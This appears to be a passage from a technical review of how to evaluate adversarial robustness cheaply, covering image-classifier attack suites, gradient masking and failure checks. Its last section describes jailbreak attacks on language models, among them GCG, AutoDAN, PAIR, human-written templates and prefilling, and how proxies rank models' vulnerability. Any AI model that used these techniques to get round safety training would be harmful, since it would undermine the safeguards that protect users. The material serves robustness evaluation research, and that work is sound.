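Testing 1,000 images instead of 10,000 cuts computation by 90% and doesn't require deciding which attacks to drop. This is common. Melis and colleagues used 1,000 images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes on 1,024.

Testing on a sample of the images leaves the attack on each image as strong as before, so the score has no systematic upward bias. But the sample may contain unusually easy or hard images, which can push its score above or below that of the whole test set. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore still an upper bound for the sampled images, but is no longer guaranteed to be one for the full test set. Sampling error matters most when two defenses have similar scores. With 1,000 images, the PreActResNet and the XCiT differ by five images, or half a percentage point.

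### One perturbation size or the whole curve

Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is one point on a curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness for every value of ε, and gave a simple example in which the more accurate of two classifiers depends on ε. The first, a linear classifier, averages many weak features. It is accurate on unaltered data, but small changes to all the features at once are enough to defeat it. The second relies on a single strong feature, so it is less accurate at ε = 0 but much harder to defeat at larger values.

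Real models behave this way too. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) drew the curves of CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that they crossed several times. It also compared five classifiers by three measures, each taken at a single perturbation size, and found that the measures ranked the classifiers differently.

In the largest recent study of the problem, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defenses. They ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes (ε) and ranked the defenses at each. Over this range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet defenses moved at least two under ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable at the ends of the range, because ranks depend on ordinary accuracy when ε is tiny and on the few images still classified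 correctly when it is very large.

Testing at only one perturbation size is a more substantial change, because the ranking of defenses can depend on the size chosen. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. The second model does better at larger perturbations, and the area under its full curve of accuracy against perturbation size is slightly larger.

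The choice of norm affects the ranking at least as much as the perturbation size does. The defense that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞, judged by the whole curve, ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Testing one norm at one value of ε saves a lot of computation and is reasonable if the threat model specifies both. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects an arbitrary choice.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

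AutoAttack has to be run again at every ε to plot robust accuracy against ε. Scionis and colleagues avoid this with minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation found for image x, robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which d(x) is larger than ε, so one run gives the whole curve. An attack may miss the true minimum, so d(x) can be too large but never too small, and the curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy at every ε.

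Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including their own adaptation of APGD. This version shrinks the allowed region after a success and expands it after a failure, instead of keeping ε fixed. All seven can target particular wrong classes, and five can restart from random points.

The attack frontier is the best result the whole pool can achieve. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and these minimums together produce the lowest curve. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which comes from AttackBench, measures how close a single attack or a suite gets to that curve:

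AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier's curve).

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε_min is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. All areas cover perturbation sizes from 0 to ε_min. The product ρ(0) · ε_min is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded, so the index is the area the attack removes divided by the area the frontier removes. It is 0 for an attack that never succeeds within ε_min and 1 for one that matches the frontier.

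Here is an invented example with four images, all classified correctly to begin with. The numbers under each image are the smallest perturbations found.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area under curve | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, 200 queries | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.83 |
| Attack A, 300 queries | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.625 | 0.92 |
| Attack B, 500 queries | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.83 |
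| Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε = 4, so an attack that failed on every image would leave an area of 4. The area under each curve is the average of its four distances, because none is above 4. Attack A with 200 queries removes 1.25 from the area of 4 and the frontier removes 1.5, so A's AOI is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83. Attack B is no better than A on its own, but the two together reach the frontier because they do well on different images.

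The index depends on which attacks are in the pool. An AOI of 1 means that no attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation, but smaller ones may still exist.

### Choosing attacks by gain per query

Trying every combination of attacks and budgets would take far too long, so Scionis and colleagues build their suites greedily. They start with an empty suite and consider every way of giving one attack more queries. Each possible change gets the score

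(new AOI − old AOI) / queries added,

with the AOI averaged over a set of defenses. They apply the change with the highest score and repeat until the budget is gone or nothing helps.

In the example, attack A comes first because it gains 0.83 with 200 queries. The next choice is between giving A another 100 queries, which gains 0.08, and adding B with 500, which gains 0.17. B's gain is about twice as large but needs five times as many queries, so A gets the next 100. B is added afterwards if the budget allows.

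Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a forerunner of this idea, AutoAE, to build suites for a single ε in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE adds whichever attack and number of rounds break the most additional images per round. They proved that the resulting success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any suite of the same total length could achieve. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never breaks more additional images after other attacks have been added to the suite. It covers only the defense and the images used to build the suite.

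How well a suite works on other defenses has to be tested. Liu and colleagues built AutoAE's suites on two fairly weak CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on 45 leading defenses. The suites were limited to 1,000 rounds, about as many as AutoAttack's two APGD parts use. On 44 of the defenses, AutoAE matched or beat both AutoAttack and another automatically built suite, and on 29 it gave a lower robust accuracy than any on record.

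Liu and colleagues also built a suite specifically for the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defense of the time and reported that it cut robust accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. That figure is hard to believe, because a table Pan and colleagues published in 2025 still gives 66.56% as the best known result for this model, and their own attack lowered accuracy only to 66.51%.

### Suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries

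Scionis and colleagues split their 30 defenses at random into 17 for building the suites and 13 for testing them, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defenses in both groups. They ran every attack in the pool once on the 17 training defenses, for up to 1,000 queries per run, and recorded the best perturbation size at regular intervals. The greedy procedure could then look up the result of a shorter run without attacking the models again. This preparation takes a lot of computation, and the query budgets don't include it, but anyone who uses the finished suites can skip it.

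The suite for each norm was saved when it reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the smallest suite uses 800 queries on the FMN attack and the rest on APGD with two different losses, including 1,800 on random restarts and none on target classes. Under ℓ0 and ℓ2, the largest suites use more than a third of their queries on target classes. There is evidently no general rule for whether restarts or targets should go first.

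Each suite contains the one before it, and each short run is the beginning of a longer run with the same schedule. Someone who has finished the 4,000-query suite can therefore continue to 8,000 queries without starting again, and the curve can only go down.

The suites worked almost as well on the 13 held-out defenses as on the 17 training defenses, with average AOIs less than 0.4 percentage points apart. The table shows the number of held-out defenses on which the suites did at least as well as AutoAttack, first by AOI and then by robust accuracy at the standard ε.

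| Norm | Measure | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | AOI | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1 | Accuracy at standard ε | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | AOI | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | Accuracy at standard ε | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | AOI | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ | Accuracy at standard ε | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2, where robust accuracy at the standard ε averaged 1.5 points lower with the largest suite than with AutoAttack. The average was 0.6 points lower under ℓ1 and 0.2 points higher under ℓ∞. The AOI comparison is a little less certain because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the points with straight lines, which can slightly misstate the area.

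Whether the new suites reduce the number of queries depends on whether the evaluator wants a score at one ε or the whole curve. At the standard ε, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the held-out defenses under ℓ∞. It needs few queries on weak models because it stops attacking images it has broken, while a minimum-norm suite uses its full query budget on every image. Under ℓ1, AutoAttack never needed more than 3,682 queries per image on a held-out defense, so even the smallest new suite uses more queries on all 13. For a score at one ε, AutoAttack's two APGD parts use far fewer queries than any of the new suites. The new suites use fewer queries when the evaluator wants the curve, since ten AutoAttack runs on a robust model can take tens of thousands of queries per image.

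### Whether 4,000 queries rank defenses as 12,000 do

Scionis and colleagues use a second index, the Defense Optimality Index, to rank defenses without choosing an ε. The index is the area under a defense's curve divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary model. On each image, this model is as hard to fool as the best real defense for that image. A higher index means a more robust defense.

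Two data sets and four norms make eight rankings. Six of them are the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The ℓ1 ranking for CIFAR-10 differs only in the order of two defenses that are practically tied at 4,000 queries. In the ℓ0 ranking for CIFAR-10, five of the 190 pairs reverse between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, for a Kendall's tau of about 0.94. By 8,000 queries, all five are in the same order as at 12,000.

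The ℓ0 exception arose because the small suite overestimated some defenses more than others. One model that lost a place was trained specifically against ℓ0 perturbations. The 4,000-query suite had an AOI of only 91.1% on it, the lowest for any of the 30 defenses, compared with 96.8% on the model that overtook it. A second model trained against ℓ0 perturbations had the next lowest AOI, 92.5%, but kept first place because it was more than ten points ahead.

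The small suite also ranks defenses well at a single perturbation size. At ε = 8/255, ignoring ties, it orders only one pair of CIFAR-10 defenses differently from AutoAttack, and AutoAttack separates those two by a single image in 1,000. However, the defenses range from over 60% robust accuracy down to zero, which makes them easier to rank than close competitors.

A small suite can rule out a defense based on its whole curve as well as on a single score. In an ℓ∞ example from Scionis and colleagues, a new candidate's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defense's curve after 12,000 at every perturbation size, so the evaluator can reject the candidate after a third of the budget. If the curves cross or nearly touch, the evaluator continues the same run.

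All the attacks in the pool depend on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't properly evaluate defenses that make gradients misleading. The AOI wouldn't reveal the problem, because if every attack in the pool fails on the same images, the frontier is too high as well, and a suite can score close to 100% while greatly overestimating the defense's robustness. The three suites would also agree with each other, because extra queries for the same kinds of attack wouldn't help. Finding the last eleven points on k-winners-take-all required an attack that ignores gradients.

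## Image classifiers: when the cheap ranking holds and when it collapses

Croce and Hein published results for 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, with a separate score for each of AutoAttack's four attacks. A reader can treat one attack as the small suite and all four as the full suite, then check how closely the two rankings match. The models date from 2018 to 2020, so they are a historical example rather than a guide to current defenses.

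### Twenty-five defenses ranked by one attack

Of the attacks in AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy loss uses the fewest queries, 200 per image. On the ten models that AutoAttack ranks highest, it puts 44 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the full suite, for a Kendall's tau of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. The two models it swaps are only 0.13 percentage points apart under AutoAttack.

Over all 25 models, it reverses 116 of the 300 pairs, and tau falls to (184 − 116)/300, or 0.23. These are the first five models in the cheap ranking:

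| Rank, APGD with cross-entropy | Defense | Robust accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Rank, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 25 |
| 2 | Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 3 | Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 4 | Feature scattering | 64.42% | 36.64% | 16 |
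| 5 | Adversarial training with extra unlabeled data | 61.74% | 59.53% | 1 |

The good result for the top ten doesn't help someone who has only the small suite's scores, because identifying those ten models requires the full suite. Only four of them are among the ten that the small suite ranks highest. Within this second group, APGD with cross-entropy reverses 31 of the 45 pairs, so tau is −0.38, and reversing the order would have matched the full suite's ranking better. Still, running the full suite on the first five would have found the true winner, which was in fifth place.

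The small attack suite ranks AutoAttack's top ten models well because it overestimates their robustness by similar amounts, between 0.7 and 4.1 points. It overestimates eight of the other models by 8.7 to 89.5 points. Without those eight, it misorders only two of the remaining 136 pairs, and tau is 0.97. So a minority of the defenses cause the ranking to collapse, and the suite's scores alone don't show which ones.

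The table below repeats the calculation for each part of AutoAttack.

| Attack used alone | Pairs misordered, of 300 | Kendall's tau | AutoAttack rank of the attack's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 116 | 0.23 | 25 |
| Targeted APGD | 3 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Targeted FAB | 24 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Square Attack | 109 | 0.27 | 24 |

Targeted APGD takes up to 1,800 queries per image, nine times as many as the first attack, so some of its advantage comes from the extra queries. But Square Attack takes up to 5,000 and ranks the models hardly better than the attack with the fewest queries. The choice of attack can evidently matter more than the number of queries or attacks. FAB falls in between. All but two of its errors involve one model, which was trained with gradient regularization. That model has 58.13% robust accuracy under FAB but 0.26% under all four attacks together.

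The 0.98 slightly overstates how well targeted APGD does, because the attack is the strongest part of AutoAttack, the suite it is compared with. On most of these models it accounts for nearly the whole AutoAttack score. Across all the deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

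Researchers who relied on the published papers instead of a common cheap attack would have been nearly as badly off. Ranking the same 25 models by the robust accuracy that each paper originally reported gives a tau of 0.36 with AutoAttack. (Some papers used only part of the test set, which adds a little noise.)

### How extreme confidence hides the gradient

Gradient masking is the main cause of such large overestimates. Its simplest form is an unintended numerical effect, which can make a model with no robustness look almost invulnerable.

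A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Each ∇z is the direction in which that class's logit grows fastest, and the probabilities decide how much weight it gets.

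Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the gradient has weights of about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, which give PGD a direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is largest, so the classifier makes the same decision on every picture and its true robustness is unchanged. But the probability of the second class falls to about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), and the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^(−45). The computer therefore rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to 0 and the correct one to 1, all three weights become zero, and PGD stays where it started.

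The difference of logits ratio, the loss in targeted APGD, avoids this because it never computes the probabilities. In its untargeted form, for a picture that the model still gets right, it is

−(z_y − z₂)/(z_y − z₃),

where z₂ and z₃ are the second- and third-highest logits. In the example this is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. After the multiplication it is −200/300, which is the same number, and its gradient is the same too.

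Croce and Hein tested the explanation on a CIFAR-10 version of the level-set defense. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. They then divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Without this rescaling, APGD with cross-entropy gives the model a robust accuracy of 79.67%, compared with 40.22% under AutoAttack.

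A classifier can have zero gradients even when no one intended a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran 20 steps of PGD against networks that read marks on ballots, using 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles. For one ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 bubbles, and the network's average confidence was 1.0 to four decimal places. A simple linear classifier trained on the same data had no zero gradients on these bubbles. The study overcame the zero gradients with a modified difference of logits ratio loss, because the usual version needs a third class and bubbles are only marked or unmarked.

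Changing the loss explains only part of the ranking of the 25 models. Croce and Hein also ran untargeted APGD with the rescaled loss on 24 of them, with five random restarts. For those 24, tau with the AutoAttack ranking is 0.17 for APGD with cross-entropy, 0.76 for the untargeted rescaled version and 0.98 for the targeted one. The model ranked first by APGD with cross-entropy drops from 89.48% to 0.49% when the loss changes, so vanishing gradients seem to account for all of its apparent robustness. Adversarial interpolation training drops from 71.40% to 49.40% with the new loss, and to 37.54% only when the attack targets the wrong classes one at a time.

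### Randomness and parts without a derivative

Gradients can also mislead an attacker when they are large. Some defenses randomly add noise to a picture, or shift and rescale it, each time they classify it. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of random choices, but the classifier uses another set when it classifies the altered picture, so successive steps partly cancel. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker computes the gradient many times at the same point and follows the average. This multiplies the computation for each step by the number of repetitions.

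Other defenses contain an operation with no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, except at the points where the rounded value jumps. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense on the forward pass but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, often a function that returns its input unchanged.

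Ordinary training methods can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work in which TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, did so under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight. Knowing that a model was adversarially trained therefore doesn't guarantee that a low-compute attack will work on it.

### Checks for a failing attack

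Several checks can reveal a masked gradient before anyone builds a special attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a test and a fix for each.

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A component has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Use BPDA |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at points a tiny distance away | Average over many random variations |
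| The attack throws away a success | An earlier picture fooled the model but the final one doesn't | Return the best picture found |
| The attack stops too soon | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten rounds | Use more rounds or a larger step |
| The attack targets a stand-in model | The picture fools the stand-in but not the real defense | Use a stand-in that includes the whole defense |
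| The search is stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The first two tests and the last need only a few images (Pintor and colleagues used ten), and the others use information that the attack already produces. The third failure is a software bug that affected PGD in the four most-used attack libraries. The attack returned the last image it reached, even when an earlier one had succeeded.

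Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original evaluation, under APGD with each of its two losses, and after the repairs.

| Defense | Original | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with rescaled loss | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
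| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the seven defenses, at least one of the two standard attacks already comes within two points of the repaired result. The other three have noisy gradients or a non-differentiable part, so changing the loss can't help enough. Neither loss is always better. The rescaled loss fixes the evaluation of defensive distillation, which trains a network to be extremely confident. On deep neural rejection it does worse than cross-entropy, because that model gives nearly equal scores to every class and the loss then divides by a number close to zero.

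Each of the seven original evaluations triggered at least one warning, while an undefended network and an ordinary adversarially trained one triggered none. But false alarms are a problem. The last test also gave a warning for six more recent defenses, including the unlabeled-data model that AutoAttack ranks first of the 25. Pintor and colleagues concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. That seems too strong, because later attacks have seldom lowered a RobustBench score by even a tenth of a point. A warning is a good reason to try a different attack, but it doesn't measure how wrong the score is. Pintor and colleagues are more cautious about evaluations that trigger no warnings, and compare their method to software testing, which can find known faults but can't show that a program has none.

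Another sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, which is the basis of AutoAttack's built-in warning. Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy on five of the 25 CIFAR-10 models. These five include the top four in the small suite's ranking, and the suite overestimates the robust accuracy of each by at least 13.6 points. Without them, the true winner ranks first and tau rises to 0.65 for the other 20 models.

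This check misses some cases. APGD with cross-entropy overestimates the robustness of two other models by 22 and 30 points, but Square Attack overestimates it even more on both, so comparing the two attacks doesn't reveal the error.

A third check is to increase ε well beyond the threat model's limit. Robust accuracy should drop to zero once the attacker can change the image completely. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing, because adversarial examples certainly exist at that ε.

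Smooth progress during an attack is weaker evidence for ranking defenses. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. Adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar alignment between successive gradients. The number of steps before a model's first mistake separated them better. An evaluator can therefore take a smooth loss curve as a sign that the optimizer is running properly, but should not use it to rank defenses. The experiment covers one small architecture and one data set.

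### When the full suite fails

The full suite can be wrong for the same reasons as the small one. Croce and Hein tested a k-winners-take-all model and measured a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, while FAB broke none of the images that the model classified correctly. When Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

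AutoAttack had therefore overestimated this model by at least 11 points. The error would barely matter in a ranking, though. At either score the model falls between the 22nd and 23rd of the 25 defenses above, which have 26.93% and 0.28%. (Its perturbation limit was 0.031, very slightly below 8/255.)

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a failure that changes the ranking completely. They placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly alters the image, uses no rounding or randomness, and has a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow. It still masked gradients severely on all three data sets and every type of classifier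 they tried, and they found no numerical fault that would explain it.

With an undefended ResNet-18 behind the front end, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% under 50-step PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack reduced it to 1%, and an attack that computes gradients as if the front end weren't there reduced it to zero. The full AutoAttack suite gives an accurate result here because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

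Boytsov and colleagues then disabled that safeguard by combining three such models and picking one at random for each classification. Square Attack keeps a change if it worsens the model's scores, so it easily becomes unreliable when the scores come from a different model each time. They also replaced the undefended classifiers with adversarially trained ones, using three different perturbation limits in training. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. "Bypass" is an attack that ignores the front end.

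| Limit in training | Single model, gradient attacks | Single model, with Square Attack added | Single model, bypass | Random ensemble, AutoAttack | Random ensemble, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The gradient attacks rank the three single models in reverse order of robustness. Adding Square Attack corrects the order, though the scores are still far too high. For the ensembles, the complete AutoAttack ranking is the reverse of the ranking under the bypass attack. The two highest ensemble scores are within sampling error of each other, but the third is clearly lower. An evaluator who trusted AutoAttack would have discarded the most robust ensemble and kept the weakest, whose AutoAttack score is far above that of any model on RobustBench.

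RobustBench would have rejected these ensembles, since it doesn't accept random models. AutoAttack still runs on them, but prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. It took both masked gradients and randomness to defeat the two kinds of attack in the suite. When Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different adversarially trained architectures without front ends, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies slightly below the average of the individual models, as it should.

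The front ends showed two of the signs described above. Robust accuracy didn't reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the entire image. A crude version of PGD that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss also did far better than PGD with the real gradient, reducing the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 with a front end to 5%, compared with 88% under real-gradient PGD. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, the crude version did worse, leaving accuracy at 53%, compared with 42% under real-gradient PGD.

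### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere attracted attention in 2024 because it scored well on AutoAttack and also seemed to have meaningful gradients. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It then reads off predictions from several intermediate layers of the network, as well as the last, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax:

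1. For each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the layer's favorite class has a score of zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the resulting scores.

The aim is to stop any one layer from dominating the decision. This also makes the output depend on a few selected scores, and a small change to the image can change which scores are selected.

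The defense's creators pointed out that when an attack with no perturbation limit starts from a blank image and targets "cat", it produces something that looks like a cat. Robust models tend to behave this way, so the result suggested that the gradients were sound.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the original attack was inadequate. They first plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother, though a misleading dip remained. They then applied a check from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack again. An adequate attack should succeed on practically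 every picture, but this one succeeded on only 60%.

Their own attack combined known techniques, added one at a time:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
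| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, finding adversarial examples for that simpler model, and testing them on the original. Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps help average out the noise. The figures come from 100 images and ten runs, with standard deviations of one to four points, which is precise enough for differences of this size.

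Added to the 25 CIFAR-10 models above, the defense would rank first at 61.8% but 23rd of 26 at 10.9%. The cat-like pictures were real, but they can occur even when a defense has very little robustness.

The first version of this evaluation also contained a serious error. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr ran several attack stages in a row, and their program measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. A bug in an attack can misorder defenses as badly as a weak attack can. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's creators, found the mistake. The corrected version, which contains the results above, adds a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with an independent program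 that is given only the original pictures and the original defense.

### FGSM and PGD on 326 ImageNet models

Despite these failures, *Beyond Accuracy* gives some evidence that attacks that need little compute can still be useful for comparing classifiers. Its main measure of adversarial robustness uses only two attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, and PGD with ten steps. Together they take about 22 queries per image. The study divides a model's accuracy under each attack by its ordinary accuracy and takes the geometric mean of the two results.

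The study looked for ways of building and training a model that are associated with greater robustness, so most of its conclusions are about group averages. Repeating the analysis with AutoAttack left nearly all of these conclusions unchanged. Every statistically significant correlation between robustness and other measured qualities, such as accuracy and calibration, also led to the same conclusion. But the order of individual models changed substantially, which is why the rank correlation mentioned earlier was only 0.64.

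The group averages show how both can be true. Each row compares matched sets of models, and the sets differ from row to row.

| Change from standard models | Average robustness, FGSM and PGD | Average robustness, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Semi-supervised training | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
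| A longer training recipe (600 epochs) | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Vision-language models | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

The low-compute attacks correctly show that adversarial training is a large improvement and that vision-language models are less robust. They also show gains from self-supervised and semi-supervised training that disappear under AutoAttack. These are the two exceptions that the study acknowledges.

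The longer training recipe counts as an agreement because both suites show a statistically significant improvement, but the size of that improvement differs greatly. Under FGSM and PGD, models trained for 600 epochs look almost as robust as adversarially trained ones. Under AutoAttack, they keep a twentieth of their ordinary accuracy, while the adversarially trained models keep two thirds. A researcher could therefore use either suite to find out whether longer training helps at all, but someone choosing a model to deploy from the FGSM and PGD scores could pick one with almost no robustness.

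## Language models: predicting expensive attacks from cheap ones

A thorough automated search for a jailbreak can take half an hour per request on a graphics processor, while sending the model the unmodified request takes about a second. Evaluators can save most of that time by running a much weaker attack and hoping it ranks the models the same way, or by making a few attempts with the real attack and estimating what many attempts would achieve.

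### Six attacks and three proxies

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested weaker attacks as stand-ins for a full attack suite on 33 open models. The full suite combined six published attacks and tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Uses gradients to choose text to add to the request | 250 |
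| AmpleGCG | A trained model writes such additions | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | People wrote the templates in advance | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Changes and recombines the most successful prompts | 100 |
| BEAST | Builds an addition one piece of text at a time | 40 |
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request after reading the replies | 25 |

Each model gave one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next word. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed. There were more than seven million attempts across all the models.

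Beyer and colleagues compared the results with three quick tests, which they call proxies:

- Direct prompting sends the unmodified request once.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer, as if it had already agreed, and lets the model continue.
- An embedding-space attack changes the numbers into which the model converts words. It follows the gradient, much as PGD does with pictures.

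The full suite took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one H100 processor. Direct prompting and prefilling each took about one second, and the embedding-space attack took about five. At those rates, running all 300 requests on one model takes about six days with the full suite, five minutes with direct prompting and 25 minutes with the embedding-space attack.

None of the proxies belongs to the full suite, so the suite's ASR can be lower than a proxy's. A harmful answer to a direct request is still a real failure, and an evaluator can reject a model for it. A successful embedding-space attack is weaker grounds for rejection, because no user can type the altered embeddings. Prefilling falls in between, because only some hosted models let users start the answer.

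The table shows how well each proxy's ranking agreed with the full suite's on models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen. The last column converts Kendall's tau into a share of misordered pairs, ignoring ties.

| Proxy | Spearman's coefficient | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | About 1 in 12 |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | About 1 in 7 |
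| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | About 1 in 5 |

Beyer and colleagues don't label the figures for the two lower rows. The assignment here fits their conclusion that prefilling is generally the worst of the three.

Direct prompting also ranked models at least as well as the other proxies did when all the models were variants of Llama 3 8B, some with extra safety training and others tuned for general ability.

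In the third test, Beyer and colleagues compared checkpoints of one model after 1 to 300 steps of circuit-breaker training, which teaches a model to break off harmful answers. All three proxies generally rose and fell with the full suite's ASR. The paper's main text describes direct prompting as significantly better at ranking these checkpoints, but a caption describes all three proxies as similarly predictive. Either result would let a developer choose a promising checkpoint without attacking every one for six days.

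### Why direct prompting ranks well but needs many requests

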